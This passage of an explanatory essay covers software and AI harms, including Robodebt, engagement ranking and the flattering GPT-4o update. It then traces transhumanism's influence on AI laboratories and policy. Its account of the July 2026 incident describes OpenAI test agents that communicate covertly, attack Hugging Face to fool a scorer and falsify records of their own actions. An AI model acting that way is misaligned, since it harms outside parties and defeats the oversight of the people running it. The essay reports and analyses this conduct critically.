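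The harm became public within about three months. Newspapers reported that some people had first heard of their debt from a collector, and that a young man had killed himself. The Australian Council of Social Service explained the fault in the averaging to the minister in December 2016. The government's own lawyers had doubted in 2014 that averaging was legal, but the proposal that went to Cabinet left this out. Members of an appeals tribunal later cancelled individual debts because an average can't prove what anyone earned in a given fortnight. The department followed their orders in those cases but went on averaging everyone else's income. It stopped only in November 2019, after two people challenged their debts in the Federal Court and the Solicitor-General advised that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence.

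The government later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of $1.751 billion. In September 2025 it agreed to pay victims another A$475 million, which The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* calls part of the largest compensation package in the country's history. So unintelligent software with a bad rule has already changed how hundreds of thousands of people live.

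### Feeds ranked by engagement

Without intending to harm their users, social media companies choose what to show them by a measure that ignores most of what people value. The measure is engagement, which means any reaction a company can count. In April 2023 Twitter, now called X, ranked posts by predicting ten such reactions, including replying, reposting and staying on a post for at least two minutes. Furious and grateful replies both count as engagement. The company had found in experiments that people spent more time on Twitter with this ranking than with posts in chronological order, so the ranking worked by the company's measure.

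Users choose whom to follow, so it is hard to tell how much the ranking contributes to angry politics. To separate the two effects, Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). For each user, they collected the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the posts in random order.

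The researchers reported the differences in standard deviations, which measure how widely the ratings usually vary. By a common convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The ranked posts expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and were more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 each. The effects on readers were smaller. Readers felt worse about the other side by 0.17 and better about their own by 0.08, though the improvement was not statistically significant among left-leaning users.

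Users did not prefer the political posts that the ranking selected. With the ranking, they reported more anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness, the four emotions in the survey. The researchers had expected the ranking to leave people happier and less angry, since a company wants its users to come back.

People gave these ratings as they read each post, so the study can't show whether the feelings last. In a longer study, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2024) moved hostile and antidemocratic posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days during the 2024 American election campaign. Feelings about the opposing party changed by about two points on a 100-point scale, becoming warmer with fewer of these posts and colder with more. The change is small, but ten days is a short time. The experiment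 tested the effect of hostile posts, not of engagement ranking itself.

A longer experiment found no such effect. Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes didn't measurably change. The new feeds also contained more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, which may have cancelled out any benefit. Together, the three studies support the claim that ranking changes what people read and, slightly, how they feel, but they are weak evidence that it has divided a country.

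Platforms still rank posts by engagement, though Twitter's users could switch to a chronological feed. Milli's team also tried ranking the posts they had collected by how much each user said they wanted to see them. This reduced anger and hostility but may have favoured posts that users already agreed with.

### The update that flattered people

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Training on users' approval had made the model praise people and agree with them far too readily, and it also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to a copy on Longterm Wiki of OpenAI's first statement. OpenAI didn't estimate how many of them the update had harmed.

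OpenAI explained the cause in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company trains its models on several reward signals, which rate their answers. For this update, it had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

The weight given to each signal can change which answer wins. Suppose a frank answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on approval, and a flattering answer scores 5 and 9. If approval counts for 20 per cent of the total, the frank answer wins by 7.2 to 5.8. If it counts for 50 per cent, the flattering answer wins by 7 to 6. This can happen even if nobody asks for flattery and each signal is reasonable on its own. The approval signal doesn't measure whether the answer will still seem helpful next week. In its first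 explanation, OpenAI said it had put too much weight on short-term feedback.

OpenAI could have caught the fault before the release. Some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the automated tests looked good, and none of those used to approve a release measured flattery. A small group of users in a trial seemed to like the new version, so OpenAI overruled the testers. But such trials measure thumbs-up ratings, which of two answers people prefer, and how much they use the product. A flattering model will do well on all three if users enjoy flattery, so the trial was a poor check on a model trained partly on the same kind of reaction.

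OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see from users' reactions that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. This account is OpenAI's own, and the company called its explanation of the cause an early assessment. OpenAI acted quickly because any user could see the fault and because it still had a better version to restore.

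### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI took much longer to notice that its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was still testing the agents, which were not yet working for customers. The test, ExploitGym, is a set of security problems in which an agent must use a particular weakness to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. Some of the problems were unintentionally impossible because the weakness didn't allow a break-in.

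OpenAI asked outside researchers to examine what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to leave one another messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. One agent named itself PHASEONE[big] and gave hundreds of tasks to others. Some agents risked failing their own problem to find out something useful to the group.

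The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They didn't do it to steal the answers, because within hours of making contact they had worked out how to produce the hidden text without breaking into anything. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had got the text. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have passed with the answers they already had.

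They also looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the records the investigators examined contained some false entries, though all of this was on a small scale. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their task. The investigators inferred these motives largely from reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked. This is better evidence than their actions alone, but what a model writes may not fully explain what it does.

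Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the staff running the test. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked it, as a customer, whether the attackers had reached OpenAI's data. OpenAI didn't find evidence that the attackers were its own agents until 20 July. The attack had died down a week earlier, after many of the agents' runs ended for reasons the investigators couldn't establish. OpenAI didn't know about the attack then, so it can't have ended the runs to stop it.

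OpenAI found that its agents behaved worst when they had a problem that might be impossible and a lot of time and computing power to spend on it. Of the problems the agents discussed with one another, 93 per cent were among the hardest 22 per cent overall. The agents also lacked the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public products. The company has since tightened its monitoring and isolated its tests more strictly, and later paused some training.

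The outside investigation had limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at one week in July. They had to rely on AI systems to read most of the records, and they said these systems were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, but they said the report disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the work. They were not asked to examine the agents' earlier training, so they couldn't say why the agents tried so persistently to cheat.

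### Faulty rules and the people responsible for them

The Therac-25 is mostly a case of coding error, and Twitter's ranking is one of a misspecified goal. In the GPT-4o update, OpenAI trained the model on a misspecified measure, and the model learned to do what that measure rewarded. The Hugging Face attack is harder to classify. The agents were pursuing a passing score, which left out nearly everything OpenAI cared about, and in that respect the attack resembles the reward hacking researchers have seen in laboratories. But OpenAI hadn't told them to pass by any means, so they may also have learned a wrong goal in training. It wasn't deliberate misuse, because nobody had asked them to attack a real company.

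Robodebt began with a misspecified rule, but the officials who kept it going also deserve blame. The software averaged people's income because its makers had designed it to, and some of them had good reason to know that the result would be wrong. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* named two former officials who had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled another department while it was preparing the proposal for Cabinet, and in 2017 Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government.

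These cases partly fit Wiener's warning. Like the machine in his bottle factory, Robodebt and Twitter's ranking did what their owners had specified, and the owners had specified something easy to measure. But Wiener feared that people would find out too late to intervene. The Australian government found out early and had several chances to shut Robodebt down, unlike the inventor in "With Folded Hands", who couldn't change his machines once he saw what they were doing. Wiener also compared the human controller to a patient who can't feel the position of his own limbs. That comparison fits the Australian government much less well than it fits OpenAI in July 2026, which could have shut down its agents at any time but didn't know that it needed to.

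Many critics of the AI industry conclude that the main problem is accountability, and that theories of superintelligence distract from it. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues argued in 2023 that the people and companies that use AI cause its harms, and that regulators should hold them accountable. Robodebt supports this view, because the reforms its Royal Commission proposed don't depend on what goals a superintelligent machine might have. The commission recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to appeal, that departments explain in plain language how their systems work, and that outside experts be able to examine the rules. It also wanted the government to consider a body to audit such systems. In *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), the member of parliament Kate Chaney likewise called for stronger regulation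 of automated decisions in government.

Accountability has been hard to achieve even for a rule as simple as Robodebt's. The scheme lasted three years after its national launch, even though Australia had an Ombudsman, an appeals tribunal and a free press. The head of the Australian Council of Social Service complained in 2025 that the people who designed and approved it had not been held to account. The anti-corruption commission did not refer either official for prosecution because there was not enough admissible evidence.

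Those who worry about superintelligence reply that correction may get harder as systems become more capable. Appeals and audits work only if somebody notices the harm, can find its cause and can stop the system. One investigator of the Hugging Face attack, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called it a major warning shot and possibly "the last one we get". The attack gives this worry some support, since the agents tried to conceal what they had done and their owner did not notice for a week. If more capable agents got better at falsifying records, people might have no evidence to support a complaint.

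A single incident can't establish a trend. The agents tried to hide their actions but mostly failed, and they left enough records for outsiders to reconstruct much of what happened. Better isolation and monitoring might have prevented the attack, and engineers can improve both without knowing what a superintelligence would do. The incident is strong evidence that present systems can do serious harm in pursuit of a trivial target, but weaker evidence that people will be unable to correct later systems.

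The two views also overlap in practice. After the attack, METR asked for independent investigations of such incidents, The Decoder reports in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It wanted investigators to establish which safeguards were active, whether the agents had tried to deceive people, and whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour. A tribunal member could see what was wrong with Robodebt by reading the rule, but to find out why an AI agent attacked another company, investigators may need weeks or months, access to its developer's training records, and better methods for connecting a system's behaviour to its training.

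## How transhumanist ideas and people reached AI laboratories and governments

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the companies that build the most capable AI systems, all have links to people who ran or paid for the Singularity Institute. Speaker lists, grant announcements and company statements from the time document some of these links. Others are known only from what people later told journalists or wrote in posts. A few are inferred because people who could have learned from one another held similar ideas.

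### The summits and the money

The institute held its first Singularity Summit at Stanford University in May 2006. Yudkowsky and Kurzweil started the series with Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, who helped fund it. The San Francisco Chronicle called the event a coming-out party for transhumanism in the Bay Area. The speakers included Bostrom, Drexler, Max More and the environmentalist Bill McKibben, who had written a book against re-engineering human beings.

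The summits continued every year until 2012, and their speakers came from a widening circle. Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, spoke in 2007. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who were just starting DeepMind, spoke in 2010. The physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped to create Skype, spoke in 2011. Christopher Olah, later a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke in 2012. Speaking at a summit does not prove agreement with its ideas. The psychologist Steven Pinker, now a well-known sceptic about the danger, also spoke in 2012.

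Legg's connection began before the summits, when he worked for Ben Goertzel's company Webmind around 2000. He later suggested the phrase "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel as a book title. In 2011 he told an interviewer that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century".

Cade Metz reported in the New York Times in 2021 that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis and Legg to Thiel at Thiel's San Francisco house in 2010, and that Thiel's firm then made the first investment in DeepMind. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, posted in 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funded when hardly anyone took general AI seriously, had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI, and had perhaps "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". If Altman was right, Yudkowsky helped two of the most important AI laboratories get started, despite having spent years warning AI builders. Altman had first-hand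 knowledge of OpenAI, but on DeepMind he may have been repeating what others had told him.

Thiel gave the Singularity Institute well over $1 million, but he and Yudkowsky later came to hold very different views. In private lectures in 2025, which newspapers obtained, Thiel said that the Antichrist of this century would be someone who wanted to stop all science, and gave Yudkowsky as an example.

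Tallinn stayed closer to the original worry. He read Yudkowsky's writing in 2009, arranged to meet him, and began to fund the institute and similar groups. He also invested in DeepMind, and in 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round, worth $124 million, according to the company's announcement. He has said that he invested partly to keep an eye on the companies.

### From Oxford to OpenAI

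Bostrom brought the subject into a university in 2005, when he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Anders Sandberg, who had also been on the Extropians' list, worked there with him. The institute studied risks of human extinction in general, and its researchers published in academic journals and advised governments. Oxford closed it in April 2024. According to the institute, the philosophy faculty had not let it raise money or hire since 2020.

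The institute had its greatest influence through Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter that August and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The same weekend, according to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, he posted that he hoped "we're not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the operating system.

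Tegmark, Tallinn and three others had founded the Future of Life Institute that spring to reduce the risks of powerful technologies. They brought AI researchers together with Bostrom and Musk at a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, and Musk then gave the institute $10 million for research on AI safety. In July it announced 37 grants worth about $7 million. The largest, $1.5 million, went to a new centre under Bostrom, and Yudkowsky's institute received $250,000. Most of the rest went to university researchers in computer science, economics and law. Transhumanists had done much to spread the fear that led to these grants, which now also funded people outside their movement.

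In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and recommended Bostrom's book. In a second post he thanked several people for reading his drafts, including Dario Amodei and Luke Muehlhauser, who was then running Yudkowsky's institute. In May he wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public when Musk sued OpenAI.

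Yudkowsky's friends on the Extropians' mailing list had used almost the same argument. Altman may have picked it up from people in that circle, but this is an inference, since anyone who fears a competitor could easily think of it. Altman and Musk announced OpenAI that December with nine other founders, and Thiel was among the donors who pledged $1 billion.

Musk gives a more personal reason for founding OpenAI. He told the magazine *Tablet* in December 2026 that he had quarrelled with Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, about whether human beings should outlast more capable machines. According to Vedomosti's *Культ ИИ и повсеместная симуляция* (2026), Page accused him of discriminating by species, and Musk said this had prompted him to create OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. Tegmark witnessed such a quarrel and described it in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, so it probably took place. Its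 importance is less certain, because Musk has accused OpenAI of betraying its purpose and so has a reason to make that purpose sound noble.

Amodei came to AI through physics and neuroscience, and worked at Baidu and Google before joining OpenAI. He and several colleagues left to found Anthropic in 2021 because, they said, they wanted to give safety more weight. Some of the money for this generation of projects came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Its largest foundation, Open Philanthropy, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and gave Yudkowsky's institute almost $10 million in two grants in 2019 and 2020. Holden Karnofsky, who ran the foundation, was at first unconvinced, and in 2012 he published a long explanation of why he would not recommend giving money to the Singularity Institute, as Yudkowsky's institute was then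 called.

### Russell, Wiener and the engineers

Researchers could also reach the same worry through ordinary computer science. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who wrote the standard AI textbook with Norvig, had been studying since 1998 how a machine could infer what people want by watching what they do. In 2016 he and three colleagues, including Dylan Hadfield-Menell, applied this idea to the off-switch problem.

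In their model, a robot is uncertain about what its owner wants and takes that uncertainty into account. Suppose it estimates that a plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the owner and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Going ahead is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. The robot can also tell the owner about the plan and wait for her decision. If she always allows a good plan and stops a bad one, waiting is worth 6 on average (0.6 × 10). The robot therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone, whereas Omohundro's chess robot had a reason to disable it.

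That reason holds only if the owner is right often enough and the robot is unsure what she wants. If she makes the wrong choice a fraction e of the time, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, so the robot does better by ignoring her once she is wrong more than 40 per cent of the time. A robot that is already certain what she wants gains nothing by waiting, and would be dangerous if it were mistaken.

*Creating Friendly AI* had proposed a similar idea, a machine that treats its description of its goal as an approximation. Russell knew of Yudkowsky's work, and the 2009 edition of the textbook mentions it. But he already had the mathematics, and a companion paper to the one on the off switch opens with Wiener's 1960 warning about the purpose people put into a machine. Russell's research therefore owes little to transhumanist ideas, but it owes something to a Future of Life Institute grant that came through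 people who held them.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which Amodei, Olah and four colleagues published in June 2016, did more than any other paper to make the subject respectable among people who train AI systems. They illustrated five problems with a cleaning robot:

- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- Reward hacking: if the robot gets its reward for seeing no mess, it may switch off its camera.
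- Oversight: people can't check every decision, so the robot has to learn from occasional advice which objects are rubbish and which are somebody's lost phone.
- Exploration: the robot should try out new ways of mopping, but not put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Changed conditions: habits the robot learned on a factory floor may be dangerous in an office.

The first two problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" are misspecified goals, like the one in Wiener's bottle factory. The paper cited Bostrom on superintelligent agents with the wrong objective, but said that "one does not need to invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents productively. It listed the Future of Humanity Institute and Yudkowsky's institute under the heading "Futurist Community", as one of several groups with related interests. Two of its six authors, however, also had links to that community. Olah had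 spoken at the last Singularity Summit, and Paul Christiano had written a paper on logic and cooperation with Yudkowsky and others in 2014.

Safety engineers developed their methods independently of both communities. Nancy Leveson, who analysed the Therac-25, worked for decades on methods for finding hazards in complex systems before anyone applied them to chatbots. The "safety case", a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, comes from industries such as nuclear power. Britain required one from offshore oil operators after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Researchers at the British government's AI institute have since worked out what a safety case for an advanced AI system might contain.

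The government institutes drew on all these sources. Christiano became head of AI safety at the American institute in April 2024. Jade Leung, who had worked on AI policy at the Future of Humanity Institute and then at OpenAI, became chief technology officer of the British one. Their careers show a route from Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's circles into government. But both institutes also hired people from universities, industry and the civil service, and the American one belongs to an agency that mainly works on measurement and technical standards. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists politicians quote most often, became alarmed in 2023 mainly because of what systems based on their own inventions could do.

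### From singularity to testable faults

The language changed as the subject moved into laboratories. At the end of 2012 the Singularity Institute sold its name and the summit to Singularity University, a business offering courses on new technology. The institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute a month later. OpenAI's founding mission, quoted in Mother Jones' *Elon Musk hopes his new factory will help AI supplant life on Earth* (2026), was to "advance digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit humanity, and it did not mention a singularity.

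In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei said he wanted to avoid the "sci-fi" tone of people who talked about uploaded minds and space exploration. He objected to the cultural baggage of that tone, not to the plausibility of the ideas. In the same essay he used the language of public health to suggest that AI might help to double the human lifespan, which is one of transhumanism's oldest hopes.

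Research changed more than the vocabulary did. Yudkowsky's institute had mostly studied idealised agents on paper, including how one program could prove that another would cooperate with it. After 2016, laboratories increasingly worked on faults they could produce and measure. In 2017, Christiano, Legg, Amodei and three colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot to do a backflip without writing a definition of a backflip. A person watched pairs of short clips and chose the better clip in each pair. A second program learned to predict these choices, and its predictions served as the robot's reward. The training needed about 900 comparisons, which took the person less than an hour.

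The experiment offered a new way around the old problem of having to state a goal correctly in advance. Its method also gave companies a way to make language models helpful, and developers used a version of it to train ChatGPT. But a person's approval is also an imperfect measure of what they intend, and a system can exploit the difference, as the flattering version of GPT-4o did.

Concentrating on faults they could test let researchers find out when they were wrong, which nobody had been able to do on the Extropians' list. It also led them to select the faults that are easiest to correct, because people can see a fault that shows up in a laboratory and can usually repair it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky worried most about a machine that would hide its faults until correction was impossible. Since about 2023, researchers have partly returned to that problem with experiments on deception and sabotage.

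The term "superintelligence" has recently come back into use. Meta and Microsoft have named teams after it, and in 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that renamed artificial intelligence "super intelligence" throughout the federal government. The Indian Express' *Elon Musk’s SpaceXAI to be ‘SpaceXSI’* reports that agencies must use the new term on their websites and in policy documents, while the governor of California has ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". A program that sorts letters in a government office would not meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence but could count as "super intelligence" under the order, so the word no longer shows what a speaker hopes or fears.

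### Building it carefully

Altman's essay *The Gentle Singularity*, posted in June 2025, is the nearest thing to a transhumanist manifesto by the head of a large AI company. Altman (2025) wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He expected AI to speed up AI research, called this a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, and imagined robots that build more robots and the factories that supply them. He thought that good brain-computer interfaces might exist by 2035, and that some people would probably decide to "plug in". He differed from Yudkowsky's 1999 view mainly about how the change would feel, since he expected that people would still love their families and swim in lakes, and that they would soon find each new wonder routine.

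Altman proposed that researchers first solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably act towards "what we collectively really want over the long-term". Companies should then make superintelligence cheap and spread it widely, so that no person, company or country has too much of it. The first step resembles Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition, although Altman did not mention it and may have reached the idea independently. Altman gave social media feeds as an example of misaligned AI, because they satisfy a short-term preference but work against a long-term one.

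Altman did not explain what should happen if superintelligence arrives before anyone has completed the first step. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thanked Altman for sharing his thoughts but accused him of trying to convince readers that everything would be fine when by default it would not be. That November, OpenAI partly answered the question Altman had left open. *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI* (Das, 2025) quotes the company as saying that obviously "no one should deploy superintelligent systems" without being able to align and control them. That statement doesn't cover systems a company has built but not released, such as the agents that attacked Hugging Face eight months later, which were still in testing.

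Amodei had long believed that careful companies should build advanced AI because otherwise less careful ones would. In a January 2026 essay, he distanced himself from both optimists and "doomers". According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he thought that warnings in 2023 and 2024 had often used language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction", but that real danger was now much closer than in 2023.

By September, Amodei argued that AI companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, so that work on preventing harm could keep up. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) began with the benefits of AI, and wrote that his father had died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He gave two reasons for slowing down, which The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* summarises. AI systems were increasingly helping to build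 their successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what agents might do beyond their task. He thought that within six to twelve months, more capable agents could set up lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei proposed a plan with three steps that did not require companies to stop training. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that the evaluators could check its training methods as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this whether or not others followed. Next, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with help from governments where competition law was an obstacle. The last and hardest step was an agreement with authoritarian governments. Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk,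 but he also wanted to keep advanced chips from China so that a slowdown would not let it overtake the United States.

Altman agreed and said OpenAI would take the first step too. Musk also endorsed the idea, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding a release protects people from customers who might misuse a model, but it does much less against a model that escapes from its developer's computers.

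Others asked why an AI company should set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei about the dangers of a commercial race, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leader gains if everyone slows down, because its rivals have less chance to catch up. This is a good reason for somebody else to check the proposal, though it does not make the proposal bad.

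Amodei has since published a second essay with principles for legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists risk assessments, independent audits, the embedded evaluators and a speed limit meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei, the head of a leading laboratory, was by 2026 asking for a law to slow the process that Yudkowsky had wanted in 1999 to reach before regulators noticed.

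### Successors and accelerationists

Musk's tone changed over the years when he compared people to a boot loader for superintelligence. In 2014 he hoped that people were not just a boot loader. In April 2025, in a post that Trud's *Мъск* reproduces, he wrote that it increasingly appeared they were. In early October 2026 he wrote on X that "propagating super intelligence to the stars" was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

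Mother Jones took the post as support for "AI successionism", the belief that humans are a stepping stone to something worthier. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collects similar reactions, including from the psychologist Gary Marcus and from Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI. Torres is a long-standing critic of transhumanism and had been expecting such a statement, but the reading is natural. Moravec had said much the same about his "mind children", and Musk says he fell out with Page over a similar view.

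Still, Musk had not said that people should disappear, and a computer does not delete its boot loader once the operating system is running. In the December interview, he said he wanted a future in which humanity and AI both thrive (Gândul, *Elon Musk, teorii uluitoare despre extratereștri, roboți și Dumnezeu*, 2026). His other statements suggest resignation more than a settled wish to see people replaced. In July he told *The Economist* that there was a 10 to 20 per cent chance of AI contributing to human extinction. He concluded that nobody could realistically stop AI, so it was better to keep building and hope (Teslarati, *Elon Musk explains what happens when AI outsmarts all of us*). In October, asked about machines with a million times more intelligence than people, he said he hoped they would be nice to us (Semana, *Elon Musk propone cambiar las historias sobre inteligencia artificial*),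 which put him in much the same position as Yudkowsky in 1998.

Effective accelerationists want AI built faster. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posted under the name Beff Jezos, started the movement with a few others in 2022. They argued from thermodynamics that the universe favours forms of life that capture and use more energy, and that people should help this process along with technology and free markets. Even if physics does favour such growth, that does not make it good, any more than the spread of an infection is good because bacteria are well suited to it. The founders also declared no particular loyalty to biological life and said that this set them apart from transhumanists, although Moravec had no such loyalty either. Verdon's chip company, Extropic, may be named after the Extropians, but this is an inference from the similar names.

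The investor Marc Andreessen made a stronger case in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023, which lists Kurzweil and Beff Jezos among its patron saints. Andreessen wrote that slowing AI down would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. Yudkowsky had made the same argument, citing 150,000 deaths a day. At that rate about 55 million people die in a year, or 0.7 per cent of a world population of 8.3 billion. Even if AI would have prevented all of those deaths, a year's delay would save more of the people now alive than would die because of it, provided it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points. Nobody knows whether a delay would achieve that. But if the risk is 10 or 20 per cent, as Musk estimates, a year of safety work would need to remove only a small part of it to pass that threshold.

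### Stopping

Yudkowsky's institute was founded to build a superintelligent mind but now campaigns against building one. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research and seek an international agreement to halt progress towards AI more capable than humans until people understand such systems far better.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is wide scientific agreement that it can be done safely, and strong public support. People who had spoken at Singularity Summits organised the statement. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed it, as did Prince Harry and the American broadcaster Steve Bannon. Bannon is a vocal opponent of transhumanism, which he regards as a menace, and his programme has employed an editor to report on it. Because both he and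 the organisers backed the prohibition, support for it is weak evidence of what a person thinks of transhumanism.

The idea has also reached the American Congress, where Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Common Dreams reports that the bill would prohibit superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules are in place, and create a new department to oversee the technology.

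Many in Yudkowsky's circle oppose building superintelligence now but hope people will build it later. According to the 2024 announcement, he and Nate Soares thought humanity should not attempt alignment at its present level of intelligence. They preferred to enhance human beings first, perhaps by uploading, and let those more capable people solve the problem. Yudkowsky had rejected that order in 1999 because he thought nanotechnology would arrive too soon. The deadline passed without incident, and he returned to the older transhumanist plan. The writer Scott Alexander, another member of the circle, also opposes a permanent ban. In an open letter to Pinker in October 2026, which Torres quotes, he wrote that it would leave humanity in "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave".

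### Refusing the handover

In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's superintelligence laboratory, argued that AI would soon be able to automate AI research. A few days earlier Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had said he believed he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Claude, the problem for which the machine in the old story turns the solar system into computers. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reports the problem as solved, while Common Dreams reports that nobody had yet verified the proof. Wang treated the hypothesis as proved, and reasoned that AI research demands much less intellect than proving it did.

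Wang found it hard to imagine people keeping control over AI that improves itself without limits, or over a machine a thousand times more capable than they are. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes his conclusion that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". He did not say whose handover he meant, but a scenario called *AI 2040*, under discussion at the time, included one. Torres, a hostile reader, describes it as a scenario in which people first solve alignment and then willingly give power to AIs they have learned to trust.

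Wang called it lazy thinking to assume that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only question is how to make it safe. Vinge had given the best argument for that assumption in 1993, and Altman's 2015 email to Musk depended on it. If Wang is right, companies lose their main excuse for hurrying, which is that others would do the same thing anyway.

But Wang did not say that Meta would stop. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, pointed out that Wang had not proposed that Meta slow down or that the government intervene. Fithian called for an immediate end to the training of new frontier models and a deal with China. In a follow-up the next day, Wang said that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months over safety, and that Mark Zuckerberg wanted every laboratory, including Meta's, to use the vast majority of its computing power for customers rather than for recursive self-improvement.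 He did not say how much Meta was using for each.

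## Surveys and social research on what AI safety owes to transhumanism

The careers, grants and invitations that link transhumanists to AI laboratories involve a fairly small number of people. These links don't show whether those people were typical transhumanists, or how much of today's AI safety research depends on them. Surveys and publication counts partly answer both questions.

### What transhumanists wanted

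The sociologist James Hughes, once executive director of the World Transhumanist Association, ran several surveys of its members in the 2000s. Hughes (2007), in *The Compatibility of Religious and Transhumanist Views of Metaphysics, Suffering, Virtue*, reports that more than 1,100 members took part in 2004 and 2005. The association had about 3,000 members by then, so most did not answer.

Of those who did answer in 2005, 92 per cent thought it would be good "if people could become many times more intelligent than they currently are". Eighty per cent thought the same about living for hundreds of years, and 78 per cent would consider uploading if it was their only way to continue as a conscious person. Hughes wanted a short test of whether somebody was a transhumanist, so he published the ten statements that members agreed on most. None is about building a machine more intelligent than people.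 This doesn't mean that members opposed such a machine, since a statement that divided them would not have made the list.

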